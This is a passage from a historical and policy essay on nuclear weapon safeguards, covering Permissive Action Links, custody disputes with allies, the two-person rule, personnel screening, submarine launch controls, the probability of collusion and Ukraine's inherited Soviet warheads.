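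The Joint Chiefs also maintained that American custodians knew how to destroy weapons about to fall into enemy hands. Pender noticed that they did not claim the same for weapons that an ally might seize. The 1962 survey gives reason to doubt that the custodians could have acted in time. Without the quick-release equipment then in production, they would have needed 45 hours to remove all the Jupiter warheads from the missiles at one group of sites and get them airborne, even with the host country's cooperation and enough aircraft. They could disable a missile quickly by puncturing it with gunfire or damaging the equipment in the van, but this would leave the warhead with whoever had seized the site.

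The military's better objection was that locked weapons would be useless to troops cut off from headquarters. Lemnitzer told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous" and that a lock introduced too hastily could effectively disarm the United States.

Wiesner had already offered a reply in the White House memorandum. He regarded delivering the number as a problem of communication and management, and thought that, in the simplest arrangement, the number could go wherever an order to fire could go. If neither can get through, the unit has no authority to use its weapons, so the lock does not prevent any authorized use.

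This answers the objection only if every order has to come from above. A commander with advance authority under Eisenhower's 1959 instructions could not use it if the code was held at a higher headquarters that had been destroyed. The government could give him the code in advance, but then the lock would no longer restrain him. Lemnitzer was therefore describing a real effect of the lock, but whether it was a drawback or a benefit depended on how much independent authority the president wanted commanders to have.

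### Pender's objection

Stern had speculated that an interlock might help satisfy the legal requirement for American custody. Pender disagreed because he distinguished custody from control. He defined custody as Americans physically guarding a weapon and keeping others away from it, and control as ensuring that nobody can use it without authority. A lock could provide control, but it would not stop an ally from seizing the weapon or gaining access to it. Pender therefore doubted that a lock would settle the dispute with the Joint Committee.

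Pender conceded that a lock would probably remove the main motive for seizure, since an ally that wanted to fire a bomb would gain little from taking one it could not use. But an ally might still take the weapon to learn how it worked, or in the hope of opening the lock later. Anyone responsible for keeping weapons and their designs out of foreign hands has to consider these possibilities, even though they don't matter to someone who only needs to prevent a launch in the next hour.

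The law also supported Pender's position. Holifield pointed out that the Atomic Energy Act used the words "transfer" and "possession", not "custody". A lock may make a bomb under an allied aircraft on an allied base unusable, but it does not settle who legally possesses the bomb. In September 1962, three months after Kennedy's order, Holifield was still complaining of an "illegal fiction" and suggesting that Congress change the law to fit the practice. The program had barely begun, so his complaint is not a fair test of the locks, but it does show that the decision to buy them did not end the dispute, much as Pender had predicted.

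### Acceptance in stages

Senior officers first accepted locks on weapons near allied troops. In the autumn of 1961 a task force on command and control under General Earle Partridge recommended that the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department give priority to developing the locks, according to archival notes reprinted by OpEdNews. The task force found the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate, but wanted more protection against seizure of those assigned to allied forces. A year later Lemnitzer told the committee that the lock served "a useful purpose in certain areas", but he was concerned about moving too fast to put it on weapons strictly in American custody.

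The committee agreed with him. Holifield said that Kennedy's program had gone further than the committee had expected, and that locks on weapons aboard American ships and wholly in American hands might cause unnecessary delay. The legislators who had promoted the lock and the generals who had resisted it thus both saw it mainly as a way to control allies.

Several things made the locks easier for commanders to accept. NATO's commander, General Lauris Norstad, wanted more nuclear weapons for his forces, and the locks were among Kennedy's terms for resuming shipments. Rules in Europe already barred unit commanders from firing, or making final preparations to fire, without specific authority from Norstad's headquarters, so formally a lock would take away little of their freedom. And because the government could give the custodians at the bases the numbers to open the locks, a commander could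 regard the lock as a peacetime precaution that would be lifted before a war.

The name also became milder. Bellovin (2004) gives the original term as "Prohibited Action Link". In August 1962 Holifield called it a "Prescribed Action Link", and "Permissive Action Link" later became standard.

Installation was slow for a crash program. At the May 1962 briefing, officials hoped to start on the Jupiters that summer and finish them by the end of the year or the following autumn. In September 1962 Congress was still considering a request for $23.3 million, almost exactly the estimated cost of option V. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work that priority only in March 1963, nine months after Kennedy's decision. On 22 July 1964, a few weeks before the planned completion date, the deputy defense secretary wrote to the White House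 about a modified installation of the locks on various weapons.

The government moved even more cautiously on weapons outside NATO's arsenal. According to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), it put off a decision on locks for Minuteman missiles, which American crews operated on American soil, until it had a feasibility report. The last submarine missiles did not get coded devices until 1997.

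### Which kind of custody the lock replaced

Civilian custody of dispersed weapons had ended by 1959, so the custodians the subcommittee saw in Europe in 1960 were American soldiers and airmen. The dates therefore do not support the idea that the United States simply gave up civilian custodians in exchange for locks.

The motives also differed. Truman kept the bombs in civilian hands partly because he did not trust American officers to leave the decision to him. The legislators who pressed for locks were worried about allied pilots, unstable governments and saboteurs, and Bellovin also says the locks were originally motivated by concern about allies. The lock strengthened the failing arrangement with allies without replacing it. American custodians stayed at the bases, and officials told the committee that the lock would make their custody "more effective".

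Ramey saw the weak custody in Europe as a possible repeat of what had happened between the commission and the Defense Department. In both cases, officials kept the word "custody" after the custodian had lost most of his ability to refuse. A lock could restore some of that ability. Because Kennedy's program also covered American forces, it could return to a civilian president some of the physical control his predecessors had given away.

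A code lock did not restore a separate organization that could make its own judgment. The White House order assigned the Atomic Energy Commission to research better locks, and the money to produce the first ones was to come through the commission's budget. The commission had once stored the bombs, but its role was now to supply equipment for them. If the military held the codes, a commander who needed one would ask another officer in his own chain of command.

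## The case for trusted crews and the two-person rule

Military services that resisted both outside custodians and code locks believed they already had enough control. Their crews were disciplined and screened, and no one person could launch a weapon alone. The services thought a lock would prevent very few unauthorized launches, because very few crews would attempt one, but would add another way for a lawful order to fail in a war. General Lemnitzer had raised this danger with Congress.

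This argument weighs the danger of unauthorized use, which exists every day in peacetime, against the danger that safeguards will block a launch order, which arises only in a nuclear war. A service that trains for that war will tend to worry more about the second. Blair (2004) wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that Strategic Air Command was far less concerned about unauthorized launches than about safeguards interfering with launch orders. Pride also played a part. Bellovin (2025) writes in *When your security is too secure* that senior generals thought Kennedy too young, inexperienced and liberal, and took his order for locks as a sign that he distrusted the military.

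### Paired keys and launch votes

Two officers staff each underground launch control center for the Air Force's Minuteman missiles. Each officer has a key, and the keyholes are several meters apart. The officers must turn their keys within a few seconds of each other, which one person cannot do alone. *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, describes a recent version in which the crew turns a key and three other switches at the same time. This sends the crew's "launch vote", one of the two needed for a launch.

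Bellovin has read that every launch officer figured out how to turn both keys alone, despite the distance between them, by fastening a spoon to one key, tying a string to the spoon, and pulling the string while turning the other key. The story is secondhand, and "every" is probably too strong. If the trick worked, one officer could have cast a crew's launch vote while the other was asleep or incapacitated, but a launch would still have required a second crew.

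Other crews can also intervene. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) required at least two control centers to monitor each missile and be able to block a launch. A crew that saw signs of a launch command without having an authenticated order had to start blocking it immediately. To give crews time to respond, the rules set a "one-vote timer" of at least 30 minutes on some missiles and six hours on others. The timer implies that a single vote could eventually launch a missile if nobody cancelled the vote, presumably so that one surviving crew could retaliate after the others had died.

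The rules were stricter when only one control center could still monitor and block the missiles. That crew had to erase its launch codes, and the panels containing such codes went to secure storage at the support base. If the panels came back in an emergency, two full crews had to be on duty in the same center. The Air Force evidently did not think two trusted officers were enough once nobody else could stop them. But it let a lone crew keep its codes in certain states of advanced readiness, when troops are under the most stress.

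According to Wiese, several crews together can also override one that tries to block an authorized launch. The override works the same way whether the blocking crew is disobeying a valid order or trying to stop an unauthorized launch, so it would help two crews that had agreed to misuse their missiles.

### Screening and removals

Since the early 1960s the Defense Department has screened people for nuclear duties through its Personnel Reliability Program. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a review by the audit office of Congress, describes the process. Candidates undergo a security investigation, a review of their physical and mental health, and an interview with the official who decides whether to certify them. Supervisors monitor them afterward and can suspend or permanently remove anyone whose reliability is in doubt. The program also encourages people to take themselves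 off duty when under strain.

Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, compiled the department's figures for permanent removals, some of which appear here:

| Year | People in the program | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1982 | 105,288 | 5,210 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
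| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Drug abuse accounted for 30 percent of removals between 1975 and 1990. Mental, physical or character traits accounted for 20 percent, courts-martial and serious convictions for 16, poor attitude for 15, alcohol for 11 and negligence for 8. Abrams attributed most of the fall in the removal rate to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981, and found no evidence that supervisors had become more lax.

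The program later became much smaller. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) counted 10,603 people in it at the end of 2016. Another 36,464 Air Force security personnel qualified under a separate standard for people who carry firearms, so the drop since 1990 partly reflects a change in who the program covers.

A removal rate of 3 to 5 percent a year shows that supervisors acted on what they learned, but also that thousands of people passed the first screening and later proved unsuitable. The figures count people removed over a whole year, many of them for drug use or a poor attitude, and do not measure how many unstable people went unnoticed. They therefore do not support Abrams's conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were working in the nuclear forces at any one time in 1990. Few of those removed are likely to have wanted to fire a weapon.

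Two cases from the Bangor submarine base in Washington State are better evidence of what screening can miss. In July 1989 Tommy Metcalf, a missile fire-control technician on the submarine Alaska, murdered an elderly couple. The Navy reportedly found nothing wrong with how it had screened him. In January 1990 Shyam Drizpaul, who had the same job on the submarine Michigan, shot and killed two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk, then killed himself. Neither man tried to misuse a nuclear weapon, but both had certified positions in which they would have helped launch one.

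Drizpaul's peers knew that he drank heavily and carried an unauthorized handgun, and had heard him say he would have no problem killing someone. None of this reached the supervisors responsible for his certification. The Navy was seriously concerned about servicemen's reluctance to inform on one another, and a defense official told GAO that reports from peers rarely alerted supervisors to a problem. The same reluctance weakens the two-person rule, since a partner who notices something wrong may keep quiet. The department responded by drafting rules that required people to report colleagues' unreliable behavior.

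Screening also offers less protection in a war. Abrams quotes the department's description of it as "a peacetime program", with a warning that following its procedures in wartime might be impractical. Wiese explains that the program is meant to remove both people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when ordered. A crew chosen for obedience should resist a colleague's private scheme, but may be quick to act on a false order that looks genuine.

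### The Minuteman zeros

Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later founded Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons. In 2004 he wrote that the missiles had a coded lock but that Strategic Air Command had set it to eight zeros. Under the launch checklist, crews had to make sure that nobody had dialed in any other digit. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, believed he had personally ensured that the locks were installed. When Blair told him about the zeros, McNamara replied that he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

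The House Armed Services Committee later asked the Pentagon about the story. The Pentagon replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied with evidence from Air Force manuals. A manual in effect in June 1973 stated that the eight code switches on the control center's enable panel would normally be set to 00000000. To prepare the missiles for launch, a crew member turned a separate switch on the same panel, and the checklist had no step for entering a code first. The March 1978 checklist included that step. By then Strategic Air Command had replaced the panels, and crews needed a code that would arrive with the launch order.

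According to its official history for 1977, which Blair quotes, Strategic Air Command wanted to end the control center's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the center. This shows that Blair is right on the most important point, that before 1977 a crew had everything it needed to enable its missiles and the lock did not restrain it.

The Air Force's denial may still be literally true. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available for transmission to the missiles. This suggests that the panel stored the real code and that the zeros were only the setting the code switches were left at. If so, the two sides were arguing about what counts as a code. It makes little difference to the risk of unauthorized use whether the crew knew the code or had a switch that supplied it.

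Bellovin, a computer scientist, raised a different objection in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004). He pointed out that Blair had confused a PAL with a launch lock, since the Minuteman device controlled only the missile's launch. The zeros therefore do not show whether the PALs on bombs in Europe had real codes. They also did not breach Kennedy's 1962 order, which covered weapons for NATO.

The distinction makes the zeros harder to excuse, though. PALs guarded mainly against the capture of weapons, but Bellovin explained in 2025 that the coded switches on missiles in the United States were meant to control American launch officers. A launch lock that any launch officer could open therefore served almost no purpose, whereas a PAL could still hinder a foreign army that seized the weapon, even if its American guards knew the code.

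Accounts also differ on why the Air Force changed its practice. After leaving the service in 1974, Blair pressed the Air Force to activate the locks, and in 1977 he and Garry Brewer published an article on the danger of terrorists seizing a launch center. Bellovin credits him with the change. But the official history attributes it to Rivet Save, a program to save money by employing fewer crews. With fewer crews, each officer would be on duty more often, so the Air Force wanted to let one member of a crew sleep during a shift. It then needed a way to prevent the other from launching without authorization.

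According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in violation of the two-person rule, and the Air Force had knowingly ignored it. If he is right, for years neither the code nor the second officer was reliably in place, and the only remaining safeguard was the need for a second crew's vote. Rivet Save also shows that the Air Force's objection to locks was not absolute, since it accepted the risk that a code might fail to arrive once a working lock let it employ fewer people.

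### American submarines

The US Navy resisted longer. Mel Lyman, a retired submarine officer, describes its procedures in *Crimson Tide*, a Naval Submarine League article correcting a film about a disputed launch order. The order to fire contains a value that must exactly match a sealed authenticator, which the submarine keeps under two-person control. Before October 1997, once the message had passed every check, the captain announced over the loudspeakers that the release of nuclear weapons had been directed. The executive officer, the second in command, made a similar announcement over a separate telephone system. The weapons crew had to hear both announcements before complying.

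For years the Navy successfully argued that launching a missile from a submarine was so complicated, and involved so many people, that a code lock would be redundant. The argument is stronger for a submarine than for a control center with two officers, but most of the sailors involved would never see the message. They would act on the two announcements, as trained. A captain and executive officer who agreed to misuse the missiles, and who could deceive or win over the people checking the message, might not have to persuade anyone else.

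In 1992 a commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador, reviewed American nuclear safeguards in light of the Cold War's end. It recommended locking a critical part of each submarine's launch system in a safe on board and sending the combination only with the order to fire. The Navy chose to lock up the captain's key, which is required for launch. The safes came into full use on 1 October 1997. They count as a launch lock, since the missiles and warheads have no locks of their own.

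The Navy designed the system so that it would not delay a launch or lengthen the order. Each safe has two locks with the same combination, and opening either one is enough, so a single broken lock cannot stop an authorized launch. The team ashore that sets the combination works in two groups, each knowing only half of it. The crew can then work out the combination only from a value in the order.

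Lyman writes that the commission considered the danger of a rogue crew and rejected it as fallacious. He gives two other reasons for the change. The end of the Cold War made it acceptable to take slightly more risk with readiness, and the safe gave captains a second sign that an order was genuine, because separate organizations produce and distribute the authenticator and the combination. The second reason weakens part of the services' case against locks, since a captain who doubts an order may hesitate, and a lock that removes the doubt can make an authorized launch more likely. The system worked as designed in exercises and test launches during the first year.

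### British submarines

The Royal Navy has not followed the Americans. Gower, who was responsible for nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, writes in *United Kingdom* (2019) that its Trident missiles have no PALs of any kind. The UK Defence Journal's *Britain has full operational control over Trident* likewise describes a system that needs no external codes and relies on decisions within the Navy's chain of command, with authorization from the prime minister. The Americans designed their safe as a purely national measure that would not change the equipment they share with Britain.

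Britain relies on its submarine crews instead of code locks because of a policy called "last resort". Each new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each missile submarine, with instructions in case an attack destroys the British government and its means of sending orders. The commander may open it only after a long series of checks. Because there might be nobody left to send a code, each submarine sails with all the information it needs to launch. Britain could store a code on board with the letter, but the lock would then depend on the same crew it was supposed to restrain.

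Britain relies instead on pairs of people. Two authenticated operators handle the prime minister's order at every stage. On the submarine, two officers other than the commander check and decode it with two separate sets of cryptographic material, which match the sets that the officers with the prime minister used to encode it. The commander therefore cannot verify an order alone. These checks establish whether an order is genuine, but they don't physically stop a crew that has decided to fire without one.

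Robert Forsyth served as second in command and as captain in Britain's earlier Polaris submarines. In a reply to Gower's paper, he wrote that he and his fellow officer had privately agreed not to fire without positive indications that Britain was under attack. Gower called this insubordination and a breach of the prime minister's trust. The agreement made a launch less likely, so it was not an example of unauthorized use. But it shows that the two most senior officers on a submarine could secretly agree to depart from their orders, and that the Navy's screening and discipline did not reveal it.

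### The probability of collusion

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose each officer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to misuse a weapon. If two officers are independent, so that one being willing makes the other no more likely to be, the chance that both are willing is 1 in 1,000,000. Now suppose that a willing officer has a 1 in 10 chance of winning over the partner. The chance of misuse is then 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Both results come from the same formula:

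P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Here A means that the first officer is willing and B means that the second goes along, so P(B given A) is the chance that the second goes along if the first is willing. If either officer might start, the second result nearly doubles, to about 1 in 5,000.

Screening mainly lowers P(A). It has less effect on P(B given A), which depends on how the two people influence each other and what they experience together. Forsyth's agreement and the silence of Drizpaul's crewmates both suggest that P(B given A) can be high among people who live and work side by side. Crewmates can also fail together without intending to. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that three members of a Minuteman crew in North Dakota fell asleep while in possession of classified launch code devices.

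Requiring votes from two Minuteman crews involves four officers. With the same invented numbers, the chance that all four would be willing is 1 in a trillion if they decide independently. If each additional officer had a 1 in 10 chance of joining the first, it would be 1 in a million. Officers in separate control centers have fewer chances to influence one another, so the second vote probably helps a good deal against a private plot. It would help much less if a convincing false report of an attack reached both crews, because all four officers would then have the same reason to fire.

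The same formula applies to two agencies. A is an officer in the force that operates the missiles, and B is a custodian in the other agency who hands over the warheads. Employing the two people in different agencies may reduce P(B given A), though it does not make them independent. If the custodian had a 1 in 100 chance of cooperating with the officer, the chance of misuse would be 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the chance for the crewmates.

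A lower figure is plausible for rivals because, as the case for separate custody assumes, the custodian has different superiors and belongs to an agency that may gain by exposing misconduct. Crewmates also have weeks together to find out what the other thinks, and the custodian is less likely to feel the loyalty that kept servicemen at Bangor from reporting a friend.

A code lock also involves a second person, whoever can release the code. If that person belongs to the same service and receives the same reports as the crew, P(B given A) may be closer to its value for crewmates than for rivals. But rivalry does not guarantee a low value, as General LeMay's understanding with the civilian custodian suggests.

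## Whether someone holding the weapon can defeat the lock

A code lock can replace a custodian only if people who have the weapon cannot make it work without the code. Defenders of separate custody doubt that a lock can guarantee this, because a captor with enough time and skill may defeat any lock. Defenders of locks reply that a modern PAL can make a captured weapon permanently useless.

Someone who seizes a weapon without the enabling code can try to guess the code or bypass the lock, which means making the weapon work without unlocking it. A longer code makes guessing harder but does not prevent a bypass, so designers had to address the two dangers separately.

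### From combination locks to Category F

The first American locks were mechanical, and most later PALs belong to lettered categories. The published histories differ on some details, and none mentions a Category E.

| Type | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 | Two people could each know half of a four-digit code |
| Category A | 4 digits (5 in some accounts) | Electromechanical switch for missile warheads, which a crew opened with a portable device |
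| Category B | 4 digits | For bombs. A crew could unlock it from the cockpit, relock it or change the code. Later versions limited the number of tries |
| Category C | 6 digits | Limited tries. It may only have been a late version of Category B |
| Category D | 6 digits | Several codes for each weapon, including codes for training and for disabling it, and a tamper response |
| Category F | 12 digits | Similar to Category D, with a longer code and more electronics |

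Some of these changes made the locks easier to manage in a war. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's security engineering textbook, explains why weapons needed more than one code. In the 1960s and 1970s, American plans changed from a single massive strike to a range of limited ones. The president then had to be able to unlock some weapons without unlocking the rest, for example by releasing only the nuclear artillery in Germany.

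Designers had already rejected a single code for all weapons, because a technician who learned it while replacing a power supply could have opened every weapon in the arsenal. With group codes, a small batch of weapons shares a code, so a leak exposes only that batch. Rekeying, or changing the code, lets the military lock weapons again after a crisis in which it released the codes but did not fire. The weapons laboratories found that troops could not use codes longer than twelve digits under battlefield conditions.

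The United States was slow to install the newer locks. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, notes that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no lock in 1974, twelve years after Kennedy's order. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks. So for the first two decades, the strongest claims about PALs did not apply to many of the weapons that had prompted Kennedy's order.

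### Guessing the code

A code of *n* digits has 10ⁿ possible values. If the lock allows unlimited tries, a captor who enters one code every second will find the right one in at most 10ⁿ seconds, and in half that on average. The last column below instead assumes that the weapon disables itself after ten wrong codes, a limit invented for illustration.

| Digits | Possible codes | Time to try them all | Chance of success in ten tries |
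|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 17 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6 | 1 million | about 12 days | 1 in 100,000 |
| 12 | 1 trillion | about 31,700 years | 1 in 100 billion |

One code a second is fast for someone turning dials by hand. At ten seconds a try, testing every four-digit code would take about 28 hours. A machine might be much faster, but even at a thousand tries a second, testing every twelve-digit code would take almost 32 years.

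A captor who can keep the weapon long enough is certain to find the code if the lock allows unlimited tries. If the lock limits tries, the chance of success depends only on the number of tries and the length of the code, however long the captor holds the weapon, so even a short code can give good protection against guessing.

A captor with many weapons has more chances to guess a code. Anderson writes that American designers assumed a hostile government would sacrifice some stolen bombs, and some of its technicians, to get one that worked. If it stole a hundred weapons, each with its own four-digit code and a limit of ten tries, its chance of unlocking at least one would be about 1 in 10. With twelve-digit codes, the chance would be about 1 in a billion, so a long code is useful even when the lock limits the number of tries.

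The limit also conflicts with the "always" half of the always/never rule, because an authorized crew could disable its own weapon by repeatedly entering the wrong code. A saboteur could do the same without knowing the code. Bellovin describes the disabling as permanent. The weapon has to go back to the plant for reassembly, which would hardly be possible during a nuclear war.

### Bypassing the lock

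Designers recognized from the beginning that bypass was the harder problem. According to Bellovin, the early PALs were difficult but possible to bypass. Some had false markings to mislead anyone who did not have the manual. The markings might have slowed a thief, but would have been less useful against allied technicians who had worked beside the Americans for years and might have seen the manual.

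In 1961 scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory began working on a tamper response that would disable the weapon if anyone interfered with the lock, rather than on an indestructible lock. Wiesner had told Kennedy that this kind of protection would need more research. By 1964 the scientists had shown that the approach could work, and designers later built it into Categories D and F. Bellovin quotes one weapon designer as saying that a bypass should be like "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end".

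The protection depends partly on the weapon's size. Atomic demolition munitions, which soldiers carried to a target and set off with a timer, were too small and simple for designers to put the PAL out of reach. The Army therefore also kept them in containers that could detect tampering.

The strongest public claim for late-model PALs comes from a 1987 study by Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, which Anderson quotes. They reported a belief that even someone with the weapon, a set of drawings and the technical resources of a national laboratory could not detonate it without the code. If this is true, the lock serves the same purpose as a guard, at least in preventing unauthorized detonation.

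But Anderson presents the statement as the designers' goal. Bellovin, who has never had a security clearance, says only that bypassing Category F does not appear possible. The Department of Defense was more cautious in 1996, writing that PALs "delay deliberate unauthorized human acts" from achieving a nuclear detonation.

The two statements do not contradict each other. The department was describing PALs in general, and it avoids absolute promises in its manuals. It listed tamper protection separately, as an "active protection" system that may detect an attempt to interfere with a warhead and disable critical parts. Its wording therefore does not imply that anyone could bypass a Category F lock. Still, the organization responsible for the weapons has publicly promised only delay, and a planner who counts on more than delay is relying on evidence that outsiders cannot check.

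Some of that evidence probably exists. According to Anderson, competing agencies test the weapons by trying to break into them. These tests are much better evidence than a designer's confidence, and they have found faults. In one case, fragments of a memory chip survived when a control device destroyed itself, and engineers corrected the fault by changing how the device stored its codes. Nobody outside the program knows how many other faults the testers missed.

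Even a perfect lock would leave the captor with the weapon's plutonium or uranium, so Pender's objection that a lock provides control without custody still applies to the most advanced PAL.

### Time to recover the weapon

If a lock only delays a captor, the protection it gives depends on what happens during the delay. The owner is safe if

time to defeat the lock > time to notice the loss + time to recover or destroy the weapon

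A lock needs to hold until the owner can recover the weapon. If a thief takes a bomb from a base and guards catch him within an hour, a lock that would take him three hours to open is enough. If a host government's army seizes the whole base, the owner may need days to send a force, and the same lock fails. Someone trying one code a second could open a four-digit lock with no limit on tries in less than three hours, far less than the 45 hours the Americans would have needed to remove the Jupiter warheads from one group of sites.

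A lock can therefore reduce the number of guards at the weapon while increasing the need for troops who can reach it quickly. The owner must keep those troops for as long as it has the weapons, and must be willing to use them against whoever takes a weapon, even an ally.

Command disablement is an alternative to recovery. The Department of Defense defines it as a feature that, when activated, disables critical parts of a warhead. Some published accounts mention the possibility of activating it remotely. A custodian who is about to be overrun could use it to make the weapon useless without carrying it away. But the custodian has to act in time and be willing to ruin a weapon that may not end up being captured.

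The United States has relied on guards as well as locks in its own forces. Anderson writes that troops defend both the weapons and the devices that hold the codes, that inspectors arrive without notice, and that the two-person rule still applies.

Blair (1992), in *Break-Up of the U.S.S.R*, applied the same reasoning to Soviet weapons. He argued that technical safeguards work only for a limited time, and that eventually "virtually any safeguard can be bypassed". If the military lost its cohesion and could not regain control fairly soon, people who had seized a weapon might be able to use it. He considered Soviet safeguards stricter than American ones, so his argument applied to strong locks as well as weak ones. He also proposed destroying weapons that lacked modern PALs.

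### Ukraine's warheads, 1991 to 1994

The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left Ukraine with thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory but without the codes to use them. Mariana Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, counts 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and some 2,600 shorter-range, mostly smaller tactical weapons. Russia wanted them all back, and the United States supported Russia in this.

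The tactical weapons left Ukraine first. President Leonid Kravchuk suspended the transfers early in 1992, saying he had no guarantee Russia was destroying the warheads, but the transfers resumed in April and finished by the June deadline. Ukraine therefore had the most portable weapons for only about six months after independence. The last strategic warheads left in May 1996 by Budjeryn's account, or in June according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington.

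Moscow kept the codes throughout. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia and Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose association of former Soviet republics, held the authority to launch. Blair writes that the general staff held the codes for the blocking devices, the Soviet coded locks, and would send them to the firing units on orders from its superiors.

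Physical custody gradually passed to Ukraine. In April 1992 Kravchuk ordered his defense ministry to take "administrative" control of the strategic forces, which covered everything except the power to command a launch. Ukraine paid the support troops and controlled their promotions. By mid-1993 the personnel guarding the four central warhead stores had sworn the Ukrainian military oath, although the top missile commanders swore it only in early 1994. This reversed the NATO arrangement, in which the state that owned the warheads also supplied their guards. Russia had to rely on the codes to restrain the state whose soldiers guarded the warheads.

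Ukraine also wanted to be able to stop Russia from firing the missiles on Ukrainian soil. Norris reported in *The Soviet Nuclear Archipelago* early in 1992 that the agreements that set up the Commonwealth gave Ukraine's president a right to veto the missiles' use. That right could not physically stop a launch. In April 1992 Ukrainian officials discussed a "blocking button" that would. Yakov Aizenberg, who headed a Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance systems, told them that nobody could build it into the command system without Russian consent. A week later Ukraine's parliament called for "technical means" of preventing the weapons' use.

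By the autumn, according to Blair, Kravchuk had "a primitive physical veto". He could cut communications at a rocket army headquarters in Vinnytsia, through which Moscow's orders normally passed. But Moscow could bypass the headquarters in an emergency, so Ukraine could not count on cutting communications to stop a Russian launch. Ukraine had troops at the missile bases but could not launch the missiles itself. It could presumably have disabled individual missiles by force, or removed their warheads, as it later did under agreements with Russia and the United States.

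Russia did not want to depend on the codes alone. In January 1992 Yeltsin told the American secretary of state, James Baker, that Russia was considering disabling the missiles in the other republics by replacing a minor component during routine maintenance, according to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016). The plan would have withheld a part, much as the custodians of American arming plugs did, but it depended on the republics letting Russian engineers in. The archive's *Ukraine Chronology* reports that in May 1993 a Russian official told the American embassy in Moscow that Russia had removed the "flight codes" from all the air-launched cruise missiles at Ukrainian bases. These were presumably data that the missiles needed to reach their targets.

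### How long Ukraine would have needed

Observers disagreed about how quickly Ukraine could have gained control. Russian officers told TIME that Ukraine was trying to break the codes, especially those for its cruise missiles and bombs, and would need six months to a year. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) cites unnamed Western analysts who thought Ukraine could break the codes and gain full operational control within 12 to 18 months. Norris thought detonating a warhead taken from a Soviet strategic missile would be very difficult, but not impossible over the long run.

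These estimates deserve limited trust. The Russian officers had a reason to alarm Washington, which was pressing Ukraine to disarm, and TIME's conclusion that Ukraine had decided to become a nuclear power was wrong. The later article does not name its analysts or explain how they reached their figure. The estimates also concern different tasks. Opening a lock would not have given Ukraine suitable targets, a system for sending orders or a way to replace old warheads.

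Budjeryn said in Arms Control Today's interview *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (2022) that Ukraine could technically have established control of the weapons "with some effort". But the intercontinental missiles had ranges of 10,000 kilometers or more, so they were poorly suited to deterring neighboring Russia. Ukraine built missiles but had no plant for making warheads. Harvard's Belfer Center similarly concluded that Ukraine lacked key elements of a weapons program but had the expertise to develop them relatively quickly.

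If any of the numerical estimates is even roughly right, Ukraine had more than enough time to defeat the codes with a determined effort. More than four years passed between independence and the departure of the last warhead, and Ukrainian troops guarded the central stores for almost three of those years.

But there is little sign that Ukraine made such an effort. Budjeryn found that the leaders who wanted to keep some missiles mostly saw them as a temporary hedge or a bargaining asset, and that very few people argued for a lasting deterrent. In December 1992 the Ukrainian foreign ministry told Western embassies that it had refrained from trying to gain control of the explosive devices. The ministry had an interest in saying so, but its internal papers also recommended giving the weapons up. Ukraine's non-use of the weapons is therefore weak evidence of how strong the locks were.

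It is also unclear which kind of lock Ukraine would have faced. Norris reported that Soviet strategic weapons could not be launched without codes from above, and that many of the warheads had sensors that prevented arming until they detected a missile's flight. This description could fit either a launch lock or a lock in the warhead. A launch lock would have stayed behind when Ukrainian troops moved a warhead into storage, so the remaining obstacles would have been the sensors and any lock inside the warhead. Ukraine's experience may therefore be a poor guide to American PALs.

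The age of the warheads also limited what Ukraine could do. Vitaly Kataev, a Russian defense industry official, wrote in September 1994 that the warheads had a permitted life of 12 years and that those left in Ukraine were at least five to eight years old. He advised Russia to stop asking for them, since Ukraine would eventually pay Russia to take them away. Russia's foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, had warned that Ukraine could safely store the weapons for only another 24 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Warheads Risk Catastrophe, Russian Says*. Both men had reasons to exaggerate, but Ukraine did depend on Russia for warhead maintenance. A captor without a warhead industry therefore has limited time to defeat the lock before the weapon becomes unsafe or unreliable.

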